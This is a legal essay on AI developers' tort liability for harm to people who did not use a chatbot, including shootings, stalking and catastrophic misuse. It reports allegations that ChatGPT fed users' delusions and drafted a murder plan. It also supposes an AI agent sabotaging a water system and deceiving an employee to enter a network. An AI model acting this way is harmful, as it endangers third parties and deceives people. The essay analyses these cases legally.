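Design claims also help plaintiffs against a First Amendment defence. The California judge who upheld the social media verdict rejected both that defence and Section 230. According to Mondaq, she reasoned that *Moody* had not decided whether a company can be liable for harm from design features rather than content, and that the jury had been repeatedly instructed not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects. If an appeal court finds that design and content were inseparable in Meta's case, the ruling will threaten the chatbot plaintiffs more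 than it threatens Meta's other opponents, because a language model's design appears mainly in its words.

It is unclear how much the chatbot companies want to use Section 230. Semafor says Character.AI invoked it in *Garcia*, but Conway wrote that the defendants had "primarily" argued the First Amendment and the product question. Press accounts of OpenAI's November 2025 answer in *Raine* list Section 230 among its defences, but this shows little about OpenAI's confidence in it, since defendants usually plead every defence they might later need. In the Florida shooting suits, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for criminals' use of factual information, as Field (2026) reports, and neither argument depends on Section 230.

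Section 230 also became less useful to defendants in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *section 230* criticised the decision on the ground that the law's main value was ending weak cases early. A defendant with an immunity can appeal immediately if a judge refuses to dismiss the case, but one with an ordinary defence usually has to wait until the case ends. A chatbot company in a federal court on the West Coast may therefore have to go through discovery and trial before it can appeal, which gives it another reason to settle.

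### Information that people use, and systems that act

A successful speech defence would block some extensions of the duty more effectively than others. It is strongest where a model supplies information that a criminal uses, and weakest where an AI system itself takes actions on computers. FIRE, which defends the first kind of output, concedes that a chatbot's functions, which include acting as an agent in the world, may not all raise the same First Amendment questions.

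Suppose a man asks a model how to disable a water company's control system, reads the answer and carries out the attack. Another man gives the same goal to an AI agent, a model that can operate software by itself, and the agent carries out the attack. The damage and any carelessness by the developer are the same in both cases. In the first case, the developer can argue that it gave information to a reader who made his own decision, but in the second, the agent shut off the water without anyone reading its output first.

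The developer could answer that an agent's commands are also text. A federal appeals court considered a similar argument in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that computer code is speech but let the government regulate what the code does when it runs. That reasoning applies easily to agents, so this half of the asymmetry looks sound.

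But agents also act through people. An agent that lies to an employee to get into a network is using words, though the First Amendment does not protect fraud. It would be much harder to classify an agent that persuaded the employee with true statements.

The protection for information, the other half of the asymmetry, is less secure than the media cases suggest. Doctors and lawyers pay damages for careless advice, even though it is speech, because clients rely on them individually. A federal statute also suggests where a line might go. It makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student intends to use it for one. A developer that answers a stranger's question has no such knowledge, but it might know much more if its own systems had flagged the account. In the San Francisco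 suit by a woman whose former partner allegedly stalked her, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's software deactivated his account over possible "mass casualty weapons" activity and that a human reviewer restored it, according to *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech* (The Gold Report). If a jury believed that, OpenAI would be in a worse position than *Hustler* was, but a better one than Paladin, which admitted intent.

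The asymmetry holds, but it does not separate catastrophic misuse from loss of control. Both men in the water example are misusing AI, but the developer has a good speech defence in only one of the two cases. As criminals hand more work to agents, the defence will cover a smaller share of misuse.

Losing the speech defence would not automatically make a developer liable. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit indicated that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, as Techdirt's *negligence* explains. Courts must still decide which person. A negligence plaintiff would face a similar dispute over whether the developer or the customer was at fault.

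The grounds on which the families win or lose therefore matter to later plaintiffs. A ruling that chatbot output isn't speech would help all of them. A win limited to design would help the victim of an AI agent's attack more than the widow in Florida, because she must show that her claim concerns something other than the answers the gunman received, while the attack victim isn't suing over a message. If the US Supreme Court held that everything a chatbot writes to a user is protected speech, the shooting suits might end, but a company whose servers an AI agent had wrecked could still sue.

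## Would the duty protect people who never used the chatbot?

By early December 2026, the press had reported no ruling on whether an AI company owes a duty of care to people harmed by a chatbot's user or by an AI system they did not use themselves. OpenAI had asked federal courts in Florida and California to dismiss claims by the victims of two mass shootings, arguing in part that it owed them no such duty.

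If a chatbot is a product, victims who never used it can try a strict liability claim, because *Elmore* extended strict liability to bystanders. If it is a service, they have to sue in negligence, and the judge will ask whether OpenAI made the attack more likely or merely failed to stop it.

### Creating a danger and failing to prevent a crime

People seldom have a legal duty to protect a stranger from a criminal. A café owner who overhears two customers planning a burglary usually has no duty to warn the householder, even if a phone call would be easy.

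In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court explained how judges should apply this rule. A coach had sexually abused three teenage athletes, who sued the sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. The court said that a judge must first ask whether the defendant helped create the danger or had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. The judge considers the *Rowland* factors only if the answer is yes. Foreseeing a crime does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. The athletes could proceed against USA Taekwondo, which registered coaches and could bar them, but not against the Olympic Committee, which was less directly connected to the coaches.

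Non-users therefore have the strongest case if they can argue that OpenAI created the danger. That argument worked in *Weirum*, where a radio contest led two listeners to force a stranger's car off the road. Suzanne Adams's estate makes a similar argument, alleging that ChatGPT endorsed her son Stein-Erik Soelberg's beliefs that she was spying on him and had tried to poison him. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the estate claims that the chatbot's design and response patterns intensified his mental health crisis. If these allegations are true, the chatbot gave him part of his motive for killing her.

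OpenAI can cite two California appeals court decisions in reply. In *Doe v. Uber Technologies* (2022), men posing as Uber drivers abducted and assaulted three women, and the court held that Uber had not created that danger merely by running a service that criminals could exploit. *Modisette v. Apple* (2018) concerned a driver in Texas who was using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, when he hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents pointed out that Apple had patented a way to lock the app for drivers. The court found no duty, largely because the app's design was too remotely connected to the crash and such a duty would be a heavy burden.

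Neither case is quite like one in which a chatbot discusses the victim with the attacker. FaceTime carried a call and did not influence what the driver thought of the people in the other car. The comparison is closer when the user had already decided to attack and wanted practical information. Madison Askins, who filed one of the Florida State University suits in July 2026, resists the comparison. Her complaint, *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), opens with a remark by Florida's attorney general: "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." But a human accomplice has to intend to help, and it is hard to say that software intends anything. The question in a civil suit is whether the company was careless.

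### What Tarasoff requires

A plaintiff who cannot show that OpenAI created the danger must show a special relationship. The leading example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months after confiding in the psychologist.

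The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The therapists had no relationship with Tatiana, but their relationship with Poddar was enough to create the duty. The campus police also knew about the threat but owed her no duty, because they had no such relationship with her or Poddar. OpenAI can use that part of the ruling to argue that a company doesn't acquire a duty just by receiving alarming information.

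California has since limited the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. Section 43.92 of the Civil Code now makes psychotherapists liable only if the patient told them of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a suit over a young man's suicide, the court refused to extend a therapist's duties to pastors who had counselled him.

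Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, relied on the therapist's duty in October 2026. OpenAI answered on 18 November that courts should not hold it to the standard for psychotherapists (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026). Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) adds that the company relies on the statutory definition of a psychotherapist, because neither it nor ChatGPT holds a licence.

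OpenAI is probably right that it isn't a psychotherapist, and *Nally* supports its position. But courts can recognize new special relationships. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that universities owe students a duty of care in the classroom, after a student with delusions stabbed another. The reasons for the therapist's duty apply partly to OpenAI, since users confide in ChatGPT privately and the company can see what they write. But OpenAI has less power over the user. A therapist can start the process of confining a dangerous patient, while OpenAI can close an account, and the user can open another. The university's duty also protected its own students, while OpenAI has no connection with most people its users might attack.

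### What OpenAI allegedly saw

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make the most specific allegations about what OpenAI knew. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. Claims Journal (2026) reports that, according to the suits, OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the attack. The plaintiffs say that two employees reviewed the account, considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so.

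Sam Altman later apologised to the town for failing to report the account. An apology might influence a jury deciding whether the company was careless, but it does not create a duty. Plaintiffs also allege that executives put the company's image first. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that political or public relations considerations played any part. This dispute also concerns whether the company was careless rather than whether it owed a duty.

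Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in San Francisco now has 41 Tumbler Ridge suits before her, and the plaintiffs include survivors, relatives, the school district and the province. Besides its argument about therapists, OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. It also says that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November. The argument that no message mentioned the school follows *Thompson*, because a company can't warn a victim nobody has identified. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, who could have looked for the target. The drop in use suggests that ChatGPT mattered less as the attack approached. But the figures cover months after OpenAI closed the first account, so closing it evidently didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT.

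In *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, Weichel (2026) counted dozens of these motions in September. They may not produce a California ruling, because OpenAI also wants the cases heard in British Columbia. The province replied that the best evidence, the shooter's chat logs and the company's review records, is in the United States, as Capriel (2026) reports in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*. Corley has scheduled a hearing for 17 December on where the cases should be heard. A Canadian court would apply Canadian precedents. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that hosts of private parties generally owe no duty to people injured by drunk guests, though Canadian bars do owe one to people injured by drunk customers. The plaintiffs would presumably compare OpenAI to a bar, because both profit from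 their customers and can stop serving them.

The Florida suits depend more on what OpenAI should have noticed. Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Her complaint, *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), names a student, Phoenix Ikner, as the gunman. It alleges that he talked to ChatGPT for months and used it shortly before the attack to learn how his guns worked. Joshi says the conversations, taken together, would have shown any thinking human that he was planning imminent harm, and that ChatGPT should have alerted a person who could decide whether to involve the police.

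OpenAI has denied any wrongdoing, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. In court, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026). Joshi's argument concerns what a human reader would have understood, while OpenAI's concerns what the company knew. Her argument works only if OpenAI had a duty to have the conversations checked. A Florida appeal court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* in 1991, so she will probably do better with the *McCain* rule about creating a foreseeable risk, which Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*.

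James Gates, of North Carolina, is suing OpenAI over what he says was his wife's attempt to poison him. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he alleges that ChatGPT fed her delusion that he was abusive and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment. Police charged her in 2025, but prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026, saying the evidence was insufficient. Gates therefore has to prove a crime that prosecutors did not think they could prove, though the civil standard of proof is lower. Elbadil's *رجل يقاضي OpenAI ويتهم ChatGPT بمساعدة زوجته على تدبير تسميمه* says that the chats allegedly ran over months, some staying open for weeks, and that Gates argues commercially feasible moderation would have detected the planning.

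In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman who says a former partner stalked her argues that OpenAI had two warnings, a flag from its own software in August 2025 and her report in November. She alleges that staff upheld the deactivation of his account on appeal, then reversed it. She also says OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but never contacted her again. She hasn't seen his chat logs and relies on reports he sent her and emails he copied to her.

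| Suit | Basis for saying OpenAI knew or should have known | Could OpenAI have identified the victim? |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Automated flag; two employees allegedly thought the threat credible | No, according to OpenAI: no message mentioned the school |
| Florida State University | Content of the chats | Perhaps the campus, but not the people |
| Adams | Content of the chats | Yes, the user's mother |
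| Gates | Content of the chats | Yes, the user's husband |
| Doe | Automated flag, staff review and the victim's own report | Yes, because she identified herself |

Under a strict reading of *Tarasoff* and *Thompson*, Doe has the strongest claim in the table and the shooting victims have the weakest, even though far more people died in the shootings.

### Design, warning and entrustment

A claim of defective design does not depend on a special relationship, because it concerns OpenAI's own conduct, but the plaintiff still has to show that the design contributed to the attack. Joshi proposes that ChatGPT should refuse to support a user's interest in violence and flag such conversations for human review. She will have difficulty proving causation, because the gunman allegedly got his weapons from his stepmother and he could have learned to use them elsewhere. Adams's estate has a better case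 on causation if it can show that the chatbot strengthened the delusion behind the killing. Ayanian expects the negligence claims in the Soelberg case, like those in *Raine* and *Shamblin*, to depend on causation.

"Failure to warn" covers two different claims. In product law, it means not telling users about a product's dangers. Such a warning does little to protect strangers, because someone planning a murder would ignore a notice on the screen. It might, however, have alerted a confused user's family. The shooting victims mostly make the second claim, that OpenAI should have told the police or the target about a specific dangerous person. That claim requires a special relationship or some other reason to impose a duty to act.

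Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. Lending a car to a drunk friend is the standard example. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue K-Mart for selling a rifle to her intoxicated former boyfriend, who then shot her. Joshi's complaint includes this theory, according to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). Doe lists it first among her claims.

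The theory avoids the problem in *Brown*, because supplying something is an act. Doe accuses OpenAI of restoring an account it had taken away, which is close to returning the car keys. OpenAI could object that entrustment applies only to physical things, and an online account is not one. That objection seems weak in substance, because a company that runs the system for every conversation has more control than a shop that has sold a rifle. The knowledge requirement will be harder for Joshi, who has to show that OpenAI knew or should have known about this particular user. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would also struggle to meet it unless they can prove that OpenAI knew the shooter had come back after it closed the first account.

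### Why victims lost against gunmakers

The closest past case, *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), is discouraging for non-users. Relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers for marketing guns in ways that let them reach criminals. A federal jury found several manufacturers negligent but awarded damages only to one wounded survivor and his mother. The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether manufacturers owed the victims a duty of care under state law in how they marketed guns, and the New York court ruled that they did not.

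The judges feared limitless liability, because anyone might become a victim of gun violence. The guns had also passed through distributors, dealers and often several owners before they reached the criminals. The plaintiffs had not shown that different marketing would have prevented their injuries. The court said that duties to control other people rest on relationships that put the defendant "in the best position to protect against the risk of harm". It also rejected negligent entrustment, because the manufacturers had no particular reason to distrust the dealers they supplied.

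Several of these reasons are weaker for AI. No dealer stands between OpenAI and a ChatGPT user, and the company can observe how the person uses its product and cut off access. The plaintiffs in *Hamilton* could not identify the gun's manufacturer in most of the shootings, whereas OpenAI has a record of each conversation. But the number of possible victims is just as large. The reasoning in *Hamilton* therefore supports a duty concerning users the company has reason to distrust, but counts against a duty to everyone whom any user might hurt. The court left open whether a duty could arise in a different case.

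Victims of the San Francisco office shooting lost *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), but the case is less of an obstacle to suits against AI developers than that result suggests. A lower court had found that the gunmaker owed the victims a duty not to increase the risks that guns already pose. The California Supreme Court reversed under a statute on gunmakers' liability, so it never decided whether ordinary negligence law would have imposed that duty. The victims also objected to advertising that praised the gun's resistance to fingerprints, but they had no evidence that it had influenced the killer. Families suing OpenAI can show a jury the exact words the attacker read, if the court gives them access to the logs. Federal law now shields gun companies, but AI developers have no equivalent protection.

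### Would a duty to warn mean reading everyone's conversations?

ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's 2025 data, as reported by Hindustan Times, 0.15 percent of users have a conversation in any given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That comes to about 1.35 million people. A company that feared a lawsuit over every missed threat would have a strong reason to scan all conversations and report anything suspicious.

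A made-up example shows how many innocent people that might affect. Suppose 90 of the 900 million users are planning a serious attack, and software detects 81 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, it produces about 900,000 false alarms a week, or roughly 11,000 for each planner it detects. Even if it wrongly flags only one in 100,000, it produces about 111 false alarms for each planner detected. Many of the people wrongly flagged would be novelists, people with intrusive thoughts, or teenagers showing off. A visit from armed police can be dangerous for someone in a crisis.

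People may also stop confiding. One of the dissenters in *Tarasoff* warned that violence would rise because patients would avoid treatment or withhold important information. There is some evidence that violence does rise. In *Doing Their Duty*, Griffin Edwards (2014) compared US states that adopted duty-to-warn rules at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5 percent. That is surprisingly large given how few killers are in therapy when they kill, so other differences between the states may explain part of it. Still, the possibility that a duty to warn leads to more deaths deserves weight, especially if suicidal people use chatbots because they don't want anyone to call the police.

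The usual reply is that the monitoring already exists. The plaintiffs in both Tumbler Ridge and Doe say OpenAI's software flagged the account and employees looked at it. If so, a duty to act carefully at that point would not require the company to read anything more. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson PC asks whether the company's policies took account of the risk of not reporting or only the risk of reporting too much. That is a fair question, though the firm represents plaintiffs. Federal law already uses a similar compromise for images of child sexual abuse, which online providers must report if they know about them but do not have to search for.

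A company could also respond reasonably without disclosing anything to the police. It could end the conversation, restrict the account, or check that a banned user hasn't returned. Keeping banned users out would, however, require some identity checks.

A company could escape a duty based only on actual knowledge by turning off its detectors. Courts could instead ask what the company should have known, but they would then have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable, which raises the surveillance objection again. Elbadil notes that if Gates wins his suit, OpenAI might have to detect and cut off conversations in which users appear to be planning violence against particular people. A judge could reduce the surveillance problem by treating a decision to remove existing safeguards as careless in itself, without requiring every developer to build a system for finding criminals.

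A California court seems more likely to accept a duty to act on threats that a company's staff have already judged credible than a duty to search for threats. The first duty would help Doe and perhaps the Tumbler Ridge families. It would not help Joshi unless OpenAI's records show that someone, or at least some software, noticed the gunman before the shooting.

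## Could the duty reach catastrophic misuse?

If one person used an AI system to plan an attack that killed 10,000 people, the victims' families would face every obstacle that the shooting victims face, and some new ones created by the size of the loss. No court has decided such a claim against an AI developer. American courts have ruled both ways on claims against companies whose products or services terrorists used in attacks. Fertiliser makers defeated suits over the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. But a court refused to dismiss claims by victims on the ground against the airlines whose planes were hijacked on 11 September 2001.

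### Why the fertiliser makers won

In 1993 a bomb exploded in a garage under the World Trade Center and killed six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the buildings, sued the companies that had allegedly made the fertiliser in the bomb. Its allegations were strong. It said that bombers had used fertiliser before, at the University of Wisconsin and abroad, and that several European governments had restricted it. It also said that a process patented in 1968 could stop the fertiliser from exploding at little extra cost, and that manufacturers could have used the process for free since 1985. A similar record would help anyone suing over AI misuse.

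The Port Authority still lost on the pleadings. In *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit found no duty under New York or New Jersey law. The fertiliser was safe until the terrorists altered it, and its makers had no control over it after the sale. The court added that manufacturers need not prevent a criminal misuse "entirely foreign to the purpose" of the product. The judges considered such an attack no more than a remote possibility, given one accidental explosion fifty years earlier, one American bombing almost thirty years earlier and scattered attacks abroad. The makers' alleged knowledge of the earlier bombings made no difference, because New Jersey courts ask what experience across the industry would lead a reasonable manufacturer to expect, not what a particular company foresaw.

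The Third Circuit thought a duty would be "grossly unfair" and left any expansion to the legislature. It also held that the terrorists' crime was a superseding cause, meaning that it broke the legal link between the fertiliser and the deaths. The trial judge had said during argument that he couldn't believe a jury would deny the Port Authority recovery, but he dismissed the case before it reached one.

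The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (U.S. District Court, W.D. Oklahoma, 1996), the trial judge found that the fertiliser's makers owed the victims no duty because they had not exposed the victims to a "recognizable high degree of risk" of crime. The appeal court also ruled for the makers, but on the ground that the bombing was a superseding cause. It rejected the product liability claim under the consumer-expectations test because the fertiliser was no more dangerous than its ordinary buyer, a farmer, would expect. Victims of AI misuse would face the same problem with that test and would do better to argue that the product's risks outweigh its benefits.

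### Why the airlines did not

After September 11, Congress set up a fund that paid victims without proof of fault. About seventy injured people and bereaved families sued instead, along with ten organisations that had lost property. The airlines admitted that they owed a duty to their passengers, and that they would owe one to people on the ground if a badly maintained plane fell on their houses. They denied owing a duty to the people in the towers, arguing that the liability could be limitless and that terrorists had caused the crashes deliberately.

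Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the Southern District of New York rejected that argument in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). New York judges weigh what people reasonably expect, whether claims would proliferate, whether the defendant would become everyone's insurer, who could best have prevented the harm, and whether the duty would create a new kind of liability. Hellerstein thought the public expected airport screening to protect people on the ground as well as in the air. He also wrote that proliferation "should not be mistaken for size of number". There were many victims, but each had suffered an injury or property damage, and nobody could join the group later. Congress had also capped the airlines' liability at the limits of their insurance coverage.

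The airlines pointed out that no terrorist had ever flown a hijacked plane into a building. Hellerstein answered that their duty did not depend on foreseeing the method or the target, because a crash was a foreseeable result of a hijacking. He distinguished the fertiliser cases because the makers could not control who bought their product or what buyers did with it, while the airlines controlled who boarded and what passengers carried.

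Judge Hellerstein's 2003 ruling assumed that the allegations were true and left open whether the terrorists' acts were a superseding cause of the deaths on the ground. He later refused to extend the duty much further. Sebok (2009), in *The District Court Decision in the Remaining 9/11 Litigation*, praised him for dismissing some of the property claims. In that dispute, the World Trade Center's owner had argued that American Airlines could have prevented the attack on the second tower. In 2012 he ruled that United owed no duty over the collapse of 7 World Trade Center, which was struck by debris from a tower that American's plane, not United's, had hit. According to Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7*, he cited the danger of "potentially limitless liability", a concern he had found unpersuasive in 2003.

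According to *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath*, plaintiffs claimed more than $30 billion in total before the litigation ended in December 2017. No jury decided whether the airlines had been careless.

### Is a developer more like an airline or a fertiliser maker?

On Hellerstein's reasoning, whether the duty reaches catastrophic misuse depends largely on how the developer supplies its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers is much closer to an airline than to a fertiliser maker, because it sees every request and can refuse it or shut the user out, and because the user receives the model's answer as the company's system produced it.

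Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run them. These developers can't see who uses the model or for what, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards. They can rely on *Arcadian*, and victims would have to challenge the decision to publish. Whether or not the weights were published, though, victims could answer the "foreign purpose" argument by saying that general-purpose models are meant to answer technical questions, including ones about chemistry, while fertiliser isn't meant to be used in bombs.

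One weakness in the comparison with airlines is that protecting a chatbot's users doesn't necessarily protect the public. Hellerstein stressed that the screening needed to protect passengers would also protect the public, so the wider duty required nothing extra of the airlines. But spotting a suicidal teenager and refusing to help someone build a weapon require different tests and experts, and a developer could do the first well and neglect the second. Federal rules also required airlines to screen passengers. A plaintiff could argue that a developer that already screens for weapons requests has taken on the job and must do it carefully, but that argument wouldn't work against a developer that has never screened for them.

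### What the developers' own findings do to foreseeability

The fertiliser makers persuaded judges that an attack was a remote possibility. Leading AI developers would find that hard to argue. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025 OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe biological harm.

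Developers have continued to publish such assessments in 2026, and California's SB 53, in force since January, requires the largest developers to do so. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A company that reports such a risk would find it hard to argue in court later that the harm was unforeseeable.

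These findings would also help with superseding cause. In *Weirum*, the radio-contest case, the California Supreme Court held that another person's act, even a deliberate wrong, does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant careless. A safeguard against weapons misuse exists only because somebody might misuse the model, so if the developer carelessly leaves it out, the likelihood of an attack is what made the omission careless.

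The companies could respond that "we cannot rule it out" expresses only uncertainty, and the Third Circuit has said that an event that is only theoretically foreseeable does not count. They could also argue that one company's warning might show only what that company feared. That argument weakens as more companies publish similar findings, because together the findings start to look like the general experience of the industry. Even so, foresight alone is not enough under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, and the families would still have to persuade a California judge that the developer helped create the danger.

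### Would the attack have happened anyway?

A family must show that the attack would probably have failed without the developer's carelessness. The developer will say that the attacker could have used a search engine, a textbook or a rival's chatbot.

To see how demanding this is, suppose similar attackers make 100 attempts. Without the model 6 succeed, and with it 10 do. The model has raised the danger by two-thirds, but 6 of the 10 successful attacks would have happened anyway. The chance that it made the difference in any one of them is 40 percent, so on these figures alone the family loses. If only 4 attempts had succeeded without the model, the chance would be 60 percent and the family would win. For the family to win on such figures, the model must have more than doubled the risk. Courts have applied the same arithmetic in lawsuits that blame an illness on a drug or chemical.

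California's "substantial factor" test doesn't usually make it easier for a family to prove causation, because in most cases it gives the same answer as the but-for test. Conversation logs might help. If they show that the attacker was stuck for months, asked the model, and then succeeded, the jury has evidence about this particular attacker and doesn't need to rely on averages across attackers.

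The family must compare what happened with what would have happened if the same model had included the missing safeguard, not with a world without AI. A refusal would have prevented the attack only if the attacker had then given up or failed. If other systems would have answered him, each developer can blame the rest, and the case against any one of them gets weaker as more of them neglect the safeguard. When two people act carelessly and the victim can't tell which of them caused the injury, California requires each to prove that he didn't. That rule might help the family if the attacker had consulted two badly guarded chatbots, but not if he used one and could have used another.

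### Too many victims

During the New York City blackout of July 1977, Julius Strauss, who was 77, fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building while going down to fetch water. Con Edison supplied electricity to his apartment under a contract with him, but the contract for the stairs was with his landlord. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), New York's highest court held that Con Edison owed him no duty on the stairs, though a jury in another case had found the company grossly negligent over the same blackout. The blackout had affected millions of people, and the court wanted to keep liability within controllable limits. A dissenting judge objected that the majority had accepted, without any evidence, that liability threatened to ruin the company.

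In *Kuciemba*, the COVID-19 case in California, the justices also based their decision on the number of possible plaintiffs. They were also worried that each claim would be hard to prove and hard for a judge to dismiss early, because people can catch the virus almost anywhere.

Hellerstein's point about proliferation is a reasonably good answer to *Strauss* for an attack in one place, because even if ten thousand people died in a single city, the number of victims would be fixed. A disease released with an AI system's help would be much more like *Kuciemba*, because the number of victims would keep growing and many could not show where they caught it. A duty that covered the smaller attack and not the larger one would be perverse, but the cases do lean toward that result.

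The families would have two good replies. Employers did not create the coronavirus and had limited control over it, while a developer made the system that helped the attacker. And in the asbestos ruling, the court refused to count large damages against a duty. I expect a California judge would look for a narrower duty before refusing to impose any, perhaps one that covers only physical injury or applies only to developers that run the model themselves.

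Congress could make the judges' choice easier by capping liability, as it did for the airlines. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does something similar for nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that a cap limits what the operator pays but not the damage an accident can do. AI has no such cap, so a judge who accepted the duty would expose the developer to the full liability, including claims it could not pay.

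### How much care is enough?

If the judge finds a duty, the next question is breach. Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the loss, L.

A hypothetical safeguard costs $50 million and might prevent an attack that would kill 10,000 people. At $13 million a life, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the loss would be $130 billion. P here is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the chance of the attack over the period the $50 million covers.

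| The safeguard cuts the chance by | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Is it due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $13 million | $50 million | No |
| 1 in 2,600 | $50 million | $50 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 1,000 | $130 million | $50 million | Yes |

The answer depends on whether the chance of an attack is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and nobody can measure chances that small. It would take about 3,000 years without an attack to be 95 percent confident that the annual risk was no higher than 1 in 1,000, and chatbots have existed for only a few years.

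Experts could try to estimate the probability from its parts: the chance that someone tries, the chance that the model's help turns a failed attempt into a successful one, and the chance that the safeguard stops him. If they disagree by a factor of three on each part, their answers could differ by a factor of 27. One expert might say 1 in 20,000 and another about 1 in 740. Those estimates fall on opposite sides of the line, and each expert could defend theirs.

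Jurors hear witnesses and decide what a sensible company would have done, without doing this sum. They decide after 10,000 people have died, when the attack no longer seems unlikely. Hellerstein repeated an older warning against finding liability "with the wisdom born of the event", but it is hard to see how a jury could follow it.

Plaintiffs have a stronger case when the precaution costs little. A safeguard that costs $500,000 is worth having if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 260,000, so the experts' disagreement over the probability no longer matters. A developer that switched off a working filter to save a little computing time would have a weak defense, while one that declined to delay a release by six months could dispute the probabilities for years. My guess is that negligence law would do more to punish developers for neglecting small precautions than to force them to take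 expensive ones.

### The optimists and the sceptics

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, argued that existing tort law already exposes careless developers to substantial liability for large-scale harm, including harm from misuse by others, and that developers increase their exposure if they fall behind the industry's best safety practices. It also warned that courts in different states might treat misuse very differently. *Garcia* has since supported the argument on harm to users, but no ruling has tested it on misuse.

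Kierans and colleagues make a similar argument about voluntary standards. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat operator careless for not carrying a working radio receiver, though most operators didn't carry one. A company can follow industry custom and still lose in court, and a jury can use a published standard to judge what reasonable care looks like. That would partly solve the problem with the Hand formula, because a family that can point to a safeguard in a recognised standard, or one that two competitors already use, has less need to estimate P.

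I find their nuclear analogy less convincing. They say that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate, and that AI companies should be liable for misuse in the same way. But Congress designed the American nuclear liability scheme, with compulsory insurance and a cap on liability. The analogy is therefore better evidence of what a legislature can do than of what a judge would do without legislation.

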